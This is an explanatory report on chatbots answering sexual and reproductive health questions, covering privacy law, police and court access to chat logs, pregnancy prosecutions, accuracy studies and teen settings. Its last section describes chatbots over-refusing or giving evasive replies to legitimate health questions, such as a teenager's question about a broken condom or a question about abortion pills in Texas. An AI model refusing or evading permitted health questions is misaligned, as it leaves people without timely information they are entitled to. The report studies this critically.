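The main US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), protects information according to who holds it. It binds doctors, hospitals, pharmacies, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. If the man tells a clinic nurse about the sore, HIPAA covers her notes. It doesn't cover the same information typed into ChatGPT, because OpenAI is neither treating nor insuring him. Andrew Crawford, a privacy lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, described this limit in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) and added that the United States has no general privacy law that would apply instead.

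OpenAI states in *What is ChatGPT Health?* that HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products of this kind. The company sells hospitals and insurers a different version that supports HIPAA compliance. When a patient connects hospital records to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA still covers the hospital's originals but not the copies sent to the chatbot.

Some states have passed laws for companies outside HIPAA. Washington's My Health My Data Act, from 2023, covers reproductive and sexual health information. A company needs a person's consent to collect more of this data than the service they asked for requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. People can also demand that a company delete their data, and can sue over violations. OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that some of what users provide may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada. But the Act mainly protects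 people in Washington, where abortion is legal, and may not protect a woman in Texas, where it is banned.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, covering almost any company that offers services to people in the EU. Companies may process data about health and sex life only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Users can request a copy of their data, ask for its erasure and object to some uses, which gives them more control over the company than most Americans have. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither the GDPR nor the Washington law holds a chatbot to a doctor's duty of confidentiality, and neither blocks a valid warrant from the user's own authorities.

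### Advertisers and data thieves

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that in April the company changed its US privacy policy to say that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners. The current policy, from September, allows OpenAI to personalise ads for users of its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings, and to record which ads they view or click. OpenAI says it doesn't sell personal data or target ads using synced medical records. When it announced the ads, it said they would not appear next to sensitive topics such as health.

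Meta goes further with its decision, described by Kaleva and colleagues, to use conversations with Meta AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta excludes conversations about health, but the researchers question how it will identify them. A question about syphilis is clearly about health, but one about whether to tell a girlfriend about another woman may not count, although it reveals just as much. One interviewee thought that an ad for STI testing after such a conversation would be offensive. On a shared phone, the girlfriend could also learn from the ad what he had been asking about.

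Data theft is harder to assess, because victims may never find out about it. A stolen password may be enough to open a chat history, which can give a blackmailer a person's name, symptoms and partners in one place. Mistakes can also expose chats. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and in 2025 conversations that users had shared by link turned up in Google searches. Two-step login protects against a stolen password but not against a fault on the company's side.

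### What users believe about their data

The interviews by Kaleva and colleagues show how people who ask chatbots about SRH understand these risks. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of 420 people who completed a screening questionnaire, 201 were eligible. The 18 they chose to interview from this group differed in age, ethnicity, preferred chatbot, topic and concern about privacy. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

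All 18 were unsure what companies did with their data. Sixteen correctly assumed that companies collected account or technical information as well as the conversation, while two thought they collected only the conversation. Fifteen believed the company would keep copies of a chat after the user deleted it. ChatGPT does keep deleted chats for up to 30 days, and for longer where an exception applies. One imagined she would delete her data by typing "Delete" into the chat, though she doubted it would work. Two were wrong about who owned ChatGPT, and one of them trusted it more because she thought it belonged to Google.

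Eleven considered chatbots riskier than the other sources they had used, including search engines, period-tracking apps and doctors. Eleven had also given a chatbot personal information, such as their age, symptoms or cycle dates. They gave three reasons for sharing it: the chatbot asked follow-up questions, the conversation felt intimate, and more detail produced a more personal answer. If a chatbot asked the man with the sore about pain and recent partners, his reply could lead him towards a syphilis test, but it would also make the stored record more revealing.

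Most of the interviewees accepted this trade. Fifteen were comfortable with or neutral about asking SRH questions in general, often because they saw nothing unusual in them. Twelve of them felt differently about abortion, mainly because they feared prosecution. They expected a leak about menopause to be embarrassing at worst, but thought a question about abortion could lead to arrest. Kaleva and colleagues explain the contrast with a psychological theory that people protect themselves when a harm seems severe, plausible and likely to affect them. The sale of anonymous data to an unknown company seemed too abstract to worry about.

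People's willingness to ask a chatbot about abortion varied with where they lived. Of the nine in states that ban abortion, six said legal risk kept them from asking, and two had asked or would ask. Of the nine in other states, five would ask and four would not. One feared that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later miscarried, someone would treat the question as proof that she had ended the pregnancy.

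Few of them did much to protect their privacy. The most common method was holding back information, which fifteen did, while only three had used the chatbot's privacy settings. A chatbot that knows less gives a vaguer answer. One woman in Tennessee never asked Copilot her question about miscarriage because she preferred to keep the subject to herself. The case for chatbots assumes that privacy gets people to ask questions, and the lack of it kept her from asking.

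A sample of 18 can't show how common these beliefs are. The researchers interviewed only people who already used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information, so they missed anyone too worried to try them. They also didn't explicitly ask the first three interviewees about abortion.

### Courts and police

An interviewee in Virginia pointed out that nobody had yet seen the government challenge a chatbot company for its records, but such demands have since become public. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US police to have a subpoena or similar order for account information and a warrant, approved by a judge, for the content of chats. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency. Police can also ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, and then for 90 more, while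 they seek a warrant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the same 90-day procedure. If a preservation request arrives before the man deletes his chat, or while the company still has a copy, deleting it won't help him.

The number of government requests to OpenAI is growing quickly:

| Period | Requests for account information | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
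| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The figures come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests in the second half of 2025, up from 17 a year earlier. Since OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, the average user's risk is very small. But some users face more risk than others, and the table leaves out the simplest way for police to obtain a chat, which is to read it on the user's phone. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most people agree when officers ask to search their phones, even though they can usually refuse.

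In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security agents were investigating a child abuse website, and a suspect had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed them. The case did not involve reproductive health, but it shows that investigators can start with the text of a prompt and ask the company who wrote it.

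The Washington Post later counted 12 public court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot conversations. TechSpot, summarising the review, notes that the real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a student in Missouri let officers search his phone, where they found messages about smashing cars. In another, a teenager sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. A spouse in a divorce, which is also a civil case, could similarly try to obtain chats about SRH. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil requests and notifies users before disclosing their data where the law allows.

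Legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain conversations out of court, has so far given chatbot users little protection. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had asked Claude about possible defences and argued that prosecutors should not see the chats. In early 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled against him, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and it didn't concern medical questions. But a chatbot isn't a doctor either, so a woman trying to keep her questions about abortion pills out of court would face a similar objection.

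People's chats can also end up in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. In November 2025 a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names lowers the risk considerably, and court rules restrict who may read the logs, but a message that mentions a small town, a rare condition and a husband's job can still identify its writer. An earlier order in the same case had made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted between May and September 2025. In its public response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI repeated its 30-day deletion rule and the exception for legal requirements that had allowed it to keep those chats.

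### Prosecutions over pregnancy

In the best-known abortion case built on private messages, police in Norfolk, Nebraska, investigated a 17-year-old and her mother, Jessica Burgess, in 2022 after a tip from the girl's friend. Under a warrant, Meta gave police Facebook messages in which the two discussed abortion pills and how to dispose of the remains. The pregnancy was past the state's 20-week limit at the time. The mother was sentenced to two years in prison and the daughter to 90 days in jail. Police could use the same kind of warrant to obtain chatbot conversations.

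The women in the study by Kaleva and colleagues feared that chatbot logs could be used in a pregnancy or abortion case, but neither TechSpot's account of the Post's review nor the coverage of pregnancy prosecutions describes such a case. One may exist without having become public.

Pregnancy prosecutions are well documented. Pregnancy Justice, a nonprofit that supports abortion rights, counted at least 412 in the two years after June 2022, when the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision ended the constitutional right to abortion (*Pregnancy as a Crime*, 2025). The group's October 2026 update covers three years and reports 902 women and 955 charges in 23 states, according to the Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026). South Carolina, Oklahoma and Alabama accounted for 807 of the cases, or 89%.

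Most of these cases were not about abortion. Of the 955 charges, 876 were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment, mostly over drug use during pregnancy. Walker (2026) explains in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs* that prosecutors relied mainly on older criminal laws, not the new abortion bans. Only 13 allegations concerned getting, seeking or researching an abortion, and Pregnancy Justice has not released details of them. For the first two years, News From The States reports nine cases with such allegations and nearly three dozen against people who had a miscarriage or stillbirth.

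The legal danger therefore differs somewhat from the one the interviewees described. Most state abortion laws target people who provide abortions, not the women who have them. A pregnant woman in South Carolina who asks a chatbot whether the methamphetamine she took last week has hurt her baby may be creating more dangerous evidence than a woman who asks how abortion pills work. The first woman also has an urgent medical reason to ask. People who help someone else get an abortion, like the mother in Nebraska, may face charges too. One interviewee had looked up clinics for a friend from Indiana, where abortion is banned.

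### Whether searches and texts carry the same risk

Defenders of chatbots can reply that police used search histories and text messages long before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2022) reports that Latice Fisher went to jail in Mississippi after she lost a baby at 36 weeks and police found that she had searched for abortion information online. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against her. If the woman with the question about abortion pills would otherwise have typed it into Google on the same phone, using a chatbot gives police no new legal route to her data, because they could get either record with a warrant or by looking at the phone.

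The reply is largely right about the law, but the two records contain different things. A search for "misoprostol" shows interest in a drug that doctors also use for miscarriages and stomach ulcers. A conversation may give the date of her last period, when she took the pills, how much she is bleeding and what she hopes will happen. A prosecutor could more easily argue about her intentions from that than from a single word. The detail could also help her, for example by showing that the bleeding began before she had taken anything. But she can't know in advance whether it will help or hurt her, and she would be relying on a jury to read it fairly.

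Asking a chatbot creates a record that wouldn't exist if the person had asked no one. Whether a chatbot is more private than a clinic is less clear. HIPAA forbids much casual disclosure, but it allows clinics to comply with court orders and to report suspected child abuse. Pregnancy Justice's *Where did Prosecutions Occur?* reports 264 cases in which information supporting the prosecution was obtained or disclosed in a medical setting. If these belong to the same two-year count of 412, they make up nearly two-thirds of it. That doesn't mean that asking a clinic a given question is more dangerous than asking a chatbot, because a pregnant woman has to deal with hospitals anyway, and drug tests at birth probably explain many of the cases. But a woman who avoids a doctor for fear of the police and asks a chatbot instead may end up with two records, one on OpenAI's servers and one that the hospital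 makes when she goes into labour.

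## How accurate the answers are

The fourth premise of the argument for chatbots is that their answers are correct. Experts have rated most of the chatbots' recent answers to general questions in English about infections, contraception and pregnancy as accurate, and few as dangerous. Chatbots do worse on complicated cases, and an early model did much worse on questions that people typed themselves in Nepali. In several tests, answers were more often incomplete than wrong.

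### How researchers score an answer

Researchers usually start with questions they write themselves or take from search data, patient websites or a clinic's phone line. They put each question to one or more chatbots and remove the product names from the replies. This step, known as blinding, keeps the clinicians who score the replies from favouring a product. The clinicians score each one independently, usually against a national guideline.

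Clinicians who rate chatbot answers often score several qualities separately. Suppose a chatbot explains how to tell whether a genital sore is an STI. Its accuracy depends on whether its statements are true, for instance that syphilis sores are usually painless. For completeness, the clinicians check whether it left out anything essential, such as the need for a test even if the sore heals. For safety, they consider whether someone who followed the advice could come to harm. Readability scores usually come from a formula based on word and sentence length.

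Experts often disagree about these scores. In *Accuracy and Readability of GPT-4o Responses to Top Pregnancy FAQs* (Arora, Zayat and Doulaveris, 2026), two pregnancy specialists graded 100 answers and gave the same grade to 67. Most answers got the top grade, so the specialists would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement here, so kappa was only (0.67 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.21.

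These tests also leave out much of what happens in a real conversation. Researchers tend to write calm, complete questions and score only the first reply. Many send the questions through an API, a connection for software developers, which may lack the consumer product's memory and web search. These tests can't show what a chatbot would tell the man with the sore if he described the sore as a pimple, didn't mention his other partner and then argued with the reply.

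### Sexually transmitted infections

*Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, published in August 2026, reports scores for three recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The researchers, at a hospital in Jinan, China, chose 30 questions, six each on symptoms, prevention, treatment, complications and particular groups, such as pregnant women and teenagers. To choose them, they used Google search trends, patient websites and guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In July they sent every question to every model twice, in separate sessions, and collected 180 replies. Two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

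| Median result | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 5.00 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| Safety | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Understandability | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Actionability (clear next steps) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Non-stigmatizing language | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| US school grade needed to read it (target: 6 or lower) | 16.1 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
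| Reading ease (target: 50 or higher) | 30.8 | 42.0 | 40.1 |

All three models scored very well on accuracy and safety. DeepSeek was reliably less accurate than the other two, but only by about a quarter of a point. The two specialists' scores for the same reply never differed by more than one point. However, a median safety score of 5 means only that at least half the questions earned full marks, so a few replies could still have been dangerous.

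The questions were also fairly easy. The researchers excluded any that required judgment about an individual and wrote the rest in complete, grammatical English. One of the 30 asked how to tell whether a genital sore or bump is an STI, which is close to the man's question. A good general reply would list several causes and recommend a test. But he asks whether his own sore is an ingrown hair, and the right reply depends on details he may not mention. High scores on the general question are good evidence that the model has the relevant facts, but weaker evidence that it would apply them to him.

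The same question can also get a better or worse answer on a second try. The score of a model's first reply predicted the score of its second moderately well at best, and in some cases not at all, partly because nearly all the scores were high and so varied little. Arora and colleagues compared the replies directly by asking GPT-4o 50 common pregnancy questions twice, with its randomness setting at zero. The two answers differed materially for 37 of the questions. None of the answers was completely wrong, so many of these differences probably concerned what the model included. A woman who asks once might not see a warning that she would have received on another try.

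### Readability and stigmatizing language

The school grades in the table come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

By this measure, GPT-5.4's typical reply requires a university education. But the formula works badly on bulleted lists, which chatbots use often, because the researchers' program ended a sentence only at a full stop or similar mark. Suppose a reply lists symptoms in 60 words averaging 1.5 syllables, with no full stops. The program would treat the list as one sentence and assign it grade 25.5. The same words in five sentences would score 6.8. A quarter of GPT-5.4's replies scored above grade 25, so lists probably explain part of its poor result.

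The specialists found GPT-5.4 easier to understand than DeepSeek, although the formula rated DeepSeek as easier. Neither measure shows what patients understand, because no patients read the replies. Even so, the other two models' replies were also far above the recommended level, and many people would probably struggle with them. A user can ask a chatbot for a simpler version, but someone who has misunderstood a reply may not realise they need one.

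The score for non-stigmatizing language measures whether a reply avoids judging or blaming the reader. For example, "promiscuous people get syphilis" would lose marks, while "anyone who has sex can get syphilis" would not. DeepSeek and Kimi scored higher than GPT-5.4. Replies with less stigmatizing language tended to be longer but easier to read. The researchers call the measure exploratory. Only the two specialists applied it, and people who have had an STI might object to different words.

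The researchers believe they were the first to score this quality in chatbot answers about STIs, but an Italian-led team had done something similar for HIV. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Potential in HIV Prevention Communication* (De Vito, Colpani and colleagues, 2024), three experts in gender and queer studies rated the language of 130 answers that GPT-4 gave in June 2023. They judged 57 fully inclusive and found potentially exclusionary or stigmatizing terms in the other 73, but none was openly offensive.

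The graders were strict, marking answers down for "HIV-positive" and "HIV infection" because the US guide they followed prefers "people living with HIV" and "HIV transmission". One such term lowered an answer's score as much as several did. A frightened person who has just had unprotected sex may not notice these words, and would probably be hurt more by a scolding reply.

### Contraception, pregnancy, fertility and menopause

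Other researchers have tested chatbots on a range of SRH subjects, mostly with small sets of questions. On contraception, Muluk (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Platforms*, took questions from the website of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer (2026), in *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, invented ten patients and tested products including OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, used questions that nurses had written down from callers to a Melbourne sexual health clinic.

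*Comparative evaluation of AI language models in educating patients* covers women's sexual health. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* is about functional hypothalamic amenorrhea, in which periods stop because of stress, undereating or heavy exercise. In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) tested 22 models on ten women's health topics, including fertility and hormone therapy for menopause.

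| Subject and study | Models and date | Questions | Main findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV prevention (De Vito and colleagues) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 130 | 88% scored 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy; 76% got the top mark for completeness |
| Calls to a sexual health clinic (Latt and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, 2024 | 192 | 65% correct overall; 82% correct on general sexual health |
| Birth control, including emergency contraception (Muluk) | GPT-4o and Gemini, published January 2025 | 30 | Both gave high-quality answers |
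| Pregnancy (Arora and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 2025 | 50, each asked twice | 73.5% of ratings accurate and complete; 19% incomplete; 7.5% partly wrong |
| Hormonal and emergency contraception (Psilopatis and colleagues) | Free ChatGPT, free Gemini and OpenEvidence, January 2026 | 10 cases | All accurate; complete in 7, 9 and 6 cases respectively |
| Women's sexual health (*Comparative evaluation of AI language models in educating patients*) | ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek, published January 2026 | 12 | Average accuracy between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 |
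| Lost periods (*Performance of large language models as an information resource*) | ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini, published June 2026 | 11 from patients | 82% accurate for ChatGPT 4.0; 73% for the other two |
| Fertility, hormone therapy and contraception (Maurya and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, among others, published April 2026 | 10, 7 and 5 cases | Claude scored 71, 81 and 55 out of 100; GPT-5.4 scored 69, 73 and 58 |

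The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable because each team used its own questions and scale. Several of the question sets are also very small. For lost periods, the difference between 82% and 73% is a single question. In the contraception study, ten accurate answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy rate as low as 72%.

The publication date doesn't show how recent a model is either. *The OB-GYN Take on GPT*, which includes a question on how soon to take emergency contraception, appeared in January 2026, but its answers date from April 2023. They were nearly three years old at publication and may not reflect how current chatbots perform. Companies have since released newer models than any in the table.

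The Melbourne result shows how much a score can depend on what people ask. ChatGPT answered 82% of the general questions correctly but only 39% of those about the clinic itself, such as its opening hours. A model without web access can't be expected to have such details. The same researchers gave another GPT-3.5 chatbot instructions, along with information from the clinic's website and Australian STI guidelines, and it answered 85% of all the questions correctly. The nurses had answered 98.5% of the callers' questions correctly.

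### Harder questions

Some researchers choose questions because chatbots get them wrong. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), 17 clinicians, pharmacists and researchers wrote 345 questions and sent each to one of 13 models. They judged 72% of the answers correct. The benchmark kept only the 96 questions that had produced a wrong answer. When all 13 models were given these 96 questions, the failure rate was about 60%. The best model, GPT-5, failed 47% of them.

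The difference between 28% and 60% is largely due to how the questions were selected. If a teacher kept only the exam questions that some pupil had got wrong, the class's average on the next exam would fall, even if every pupil knew just as much as before. The 60% figure is useful for finding weaknesses but greatly overstates how often an ordinary question gets a wrong answer. For those 96 questions, though, it may be too low, because the checker could reject an answer only if it repeated the mistake the expert had originally found. An answer with a different mistake would pass.

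Maurya and colleagues designed each of their 47 cases to expose a particular kind of failure, such as outdated advice or a wrong dose. They scored each reply on 23 criteria, subtracting points for failures, with the largest deductions for unsafe advice, and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A reply needed 80 to count as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 72, but only 35.5% of its replies reached 80.

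GPT-5.4 was tested in both this benchmark and the STI study, with very different safety results. In the STI study, the two specialists gave it a median safety score of 5 out of 5. In the benchmark, 47.5% of its replies contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety, compared with 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies. The benchmark's cases were harder, and many involved other illnesses or medicines. Its scoring was also harsher, because a reply failed any criterion it did not clearly meet.

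Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies, and GPT-5.4 scored them again as a check. They agreed on whether a reply was correct, partly correct or incorrect only 52% of the time (kappa 0.24). They ranked the 22 models in much the same order, though, which makes it less likely that Claude Sonnet 4.6 put two Claude models first and second out of favouritism. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that some models are safer than others more strongly than the claim that nearly half of GPT-5.4's replies would hurt someone.

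Some of the criteria cover details that a short medical reply normally leaves out. All 22 models did worst on mentioning social obstacles such as cost and insurance, which none mentioned in more than about a fifth of its replies. The clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, probably too few to meet all 23 criteria. But an omission can be serious, particularly in contraception, where the models had their lowest average score.

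### A question about missed pills

Suppose a woman takes a combined pill, which contains an oestrogen and a progestin, at 9 a.m. every day. Her pack has 21 hormonal pills followed by seven placebos. She forgets Monday's and Tuesday's pills, numbers 16 and 17, and at 11 a.m. on Wednesday she asks a chatbot what to do.

The answer depends on how late she is and where she is in the pack. CDC's *Combined Hormonal Contraceptives*, part of its 2024 recommendations, has stricter instructions once 48 hours have passed since a pill was due. Monday's pill is now 50 hours overdue, so she should:

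1. Take Tuesday's pill immediately and throw Monday's away.
2. Take Wednesday's pill as well, then continue on schedule.
3. Use condoms or avoid sex until she has taken hormonal pills for seven days in a row.
4. Skip the placebos and start a new pack the day after her last hormonal pill, because she missed pills in the third week.

If she had missed pills in the first week and had unprotected sex in the previous five days, she should also consider emergency contraception. It may be worth considering at other times too. CDC makes an exception for ulipristal, an emergency contraceptive pill, because a woman has to wait five days after taking it before restarting combined pills, which conflicts with the second step.

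A reply with only the first three steps would be accurate but incomplete. The woman would take pills from Wednesday to Saturday and then stop for a week. According to the CDC, it takes seven days of continuous use to prevent ovulation reliably, so after only four she could become pregnant. If she hadn't said which week she was in, the chatbot would have to ask or explain what to do in each week.

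Psilopatis and colleagues included one case of a 34-year-old who had missed two pills. The table compares the CDC's advice with the researchers' summaries of the three replies.

| CDC's advice | ChatGPT | Gemini | OpenEvidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the latest missed pill and discard the other | Yes | Yes | No: two pills that day and two the next, if missed in week 1 or 2 |
| Use condoms or avoid sex for seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
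| In week 3, skip the hormone-free days | Mentions the risk but not what to do | Yes | Different instructions, depending on how she starts a pack |
| In week 1, consider emergency contraception after recent unprotected sex | Yes, for sex in the past seven days | Yes, for sex in the past five days | Only for sex in the seven days after the missed pills |
| Do not use ulipristal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
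| Reviewers' verdict | Accurate | Complete | Accurate |

The two reviewing gynaecologists accepted all three replies, although OpenEvidence's advice differs from CDC's on several points. The summary of ChatGPT's reply includes finishing the pack "as normal" but doesn't mention skipping the break, which could lead the woman to take the break. This omission apparently didn't affect ChatGPT's score. Beyond the essentials, a reply to this case only had to ask why she had missed the pills to count as complete, and Gemini did ask.

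The reference answer the reviewers used also left out the exception for ulipristal, so a chatbot could get a perfect score without mentioning it. A woman who followed such a reply might buy ulipristal and keep taking her pills. A perfect score therefore means only that a reply matched the reference answer, which can be incomplete.

Chatbot answers can also become outdated when guidelines change. In April 2026 the UK's College of Sexual and Reproductive Healthcare dropped its advice that women discard their breast milk for a week after taking ulipristal (European Consortium for Emergency Contraception, *UK Clinical Guideline on Emergency Contraception Updated*, 2026). A chatbot that kept repeating the old advice could lead a woman to throw away a week's milk unnecessarily.

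### Questions from users in Nepal

The questions in most of these tests came from researchers or websites, but *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* reports on questions written by 9,035 people in Nepal. Between October 2023 and February 2024, field workers held group sessions in schools, mothers' groups and community meetings, where participants chatted with GPT-3.5, mostly on their phones. Some used the plain model and others used a version with RAG that drew on Nepali health materials. Four SRH experts assessed the answers to 14,132 questions.

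Only 35.1% of GPT-3.5's answers met the researchers' full standard. To pass, an answer had to be accurate, adequate, relevant, up to date, safe, inoffensive, free of personal information, not too long and in the same language as the question. The result is out of date because GPT-3.5 is an early ChatGPT model, but it shows how several differences between studies can combine to lower a score.

Strict scoring explains much of the low figure. The experts judged 62.1% of the answers accurate, but 43.8% of those had some other fault, which leaves about 35%. The most common fault was missing information. The paper reports that 74% of all answers were inadequate, but that can't be right if 35% passed a standard that included adequacy. The percentages for the five kinds of usability fault total 100, so 74% is almost certainly a percentage of those faults, not of all answers.

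Some of the information was missing because the researchers limited the length of GPT-3.5's replies, which cut off 65% of them mid-sentence. A woman who asked about the side effects of an injection might have received a list that stopped partway through the third. These shortened replies are little evidence of what the model would have told her without the limit.

The Melbourne study also used GPT-3.5, but 82% of the answers to general questions in English were correct, 20 percentage points more than in Nepal. The model's age can't explain that gap. Language probably explains some of it, but the cut-off replies could also contribute, as could the wording of the questions, because the Australian nurses had summarised what callers asked. Latt and colleagues also counted "mostly correct" answers as correct.

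GPT-4, a newer model, answered 50 of 100 Nepali questions accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5. Twelve of GPT-4's answers met the full standard, compared with one of GPT-3.5's. Better knowledge may not explain all of the improvement, because the length limit didn't cut off any of GPT-4's replies. GPT-3.5 also scored far lower on this sample (26%) than on the full set (62.1%), so these 100 questions may have been unusually hard, or the experts may have judged the answers more strictly.

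The experts labelled 98 of the GPT-3.5 answers (less than 1%) as unsafe. That is much lower than the failure rates in the benchmark by Maurya and colleagues, but "unsafe" was defined much more narrowly, as mishandling life-threatening violence, abuse or mental health problems. Wrong instructions about missed pills would probably have counted as inaccurate but not unsafe.

Accuracy varied with script as well as language. About 84% of the questions were in Nepali, and most users typed it in Latin letters rather than in Devanagari, its usual script. In the smaller test, 17 of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers were replies in Latin letters to questions in Latin letters. It did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari. A woman who types Nepali in Latin letters might therefore get a better answer by asking for a reply in Devanagari, if she can read it easily, but she would have to know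 that the script makes a difference.

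## Refusals, limits for minors and disputed advice on abortion

The fifth premise of the argument for chatbots is that their answers are direct. A direct answer deals with the question in plain words, without needless refusal or evasion, though it can still be uncertain. If the man with the sore asks whether it is an ingrown hair, a direct answer would be "I can't tell from a description, and syphilis can look like this, so get a blood test this week." Replying that "Sexual health is an important subject to discuss with a professional" would be true but evasive.

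Adults who ask ordinary questions about infections or contraception now seem to get direct answers most of the time. The three recent models in the Jinan study of STI questions scored very well for completeness, which would be very unlikely if they often refused. Teenagers and people with questions about abortion can rely less on getting a direct answer.

### How a rule against sexual content can block a health question

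Over-refusal means declining to answer a legitimate question because it resembles a forbidden one. OpenAI's and Google's written rules leave room for questions about SRH. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, always forbids sexual content involving minors but allows other explicit material in medical and educational contexts. Google's policy bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions for educational and scientific purposes. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. The company said at the time that ChatGPT would answer health questions as before.

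Mistakes arise when developers turn such rules into software. They train the model on examples of requests it should decline, and they may add a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a message is to break the rules. "I'm 15 and the condom broke last night" mentions both a minor and sex, as a request for abusive material would. A crude filter may confuse the two, though a good model can tell them apart from context.

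Even a fairly accurate filter can block more health questions than forbidden requests. Suppose 10,000 messages mention a minor and sex, of which 9,900 are health questions and 100 are forbidden requests. If the filter stops 95% of the forbidden requests and 5% of the health questions, it blocks 95 forbidden requests and 495 health questions. About 84% of the blocked messages are then health questions. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever health questions greatly outnumber forbidden requests.

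A company can loosen the filter, but more forbidden requests will then get through. OR-Bench, a 2024 test by Cui and colleagues, gave a range of models thousands of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The test has a category for sexual content but doesn't separate health questions from the rest, so it can't provide a refusal rate for questions about sexual and reproductive health.

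Evasion is harder to count than refusal because an evasive reply looks like an answer. The 15-year-old with the broken condom needs to know that emergency contraceptive pills work best when she takes them soon, and that US pharmacies can sell her one type without a prescription. A reply about talking to a trusted adult could delay her by a day. Adults get evasive replies too. Mashable reported that, for a time, ChatGPT gave no clear answer about whether someone in Texas could get abortion pills by mail. Mashable suggested that OpenAI's safeguards might lack nuance about House Bill 7, a state law that lets private citizens sue people who send the pills to Texas, but said the reply might have been a fluke.

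### What teenagers can ask and what parents can see

Companies set different minimum ages. OpenAI and Meta accept users from 13, Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, and Google lets parents give younger children supervised access to Gemini. People can get around most of these limits by giving a false birth date, so OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. The estimate is based on the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, and when and how they use it. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT switches to its settings for teenagers. An adult can reverse a mistake by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, but a 19-year-old who wants to ask about an abortion may not want to link her face to her account first.

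OpenAI's settings for teenagers limit graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual and romantic role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards. Sexual health information isn't on the list, so a 15-year-old should in principle be able to ask about chlamydia or a missed pill. The list doesn't show how ChatGPT handles such questions in practice.

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They can set quiet hours, switch off features such as memory and voice, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. They can't read the conversations through these controls, though OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious danger, such as a risk of self-harm. A question about contraception wouldn't normally trigger an alert, but parents could still read it on an unlocked phone. Quiet hours may also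 delay urgent questions, even if parents don't intend this. A girl whose condom breaks at 11 p.m., for example, might have to wait until morning to ask what to do.

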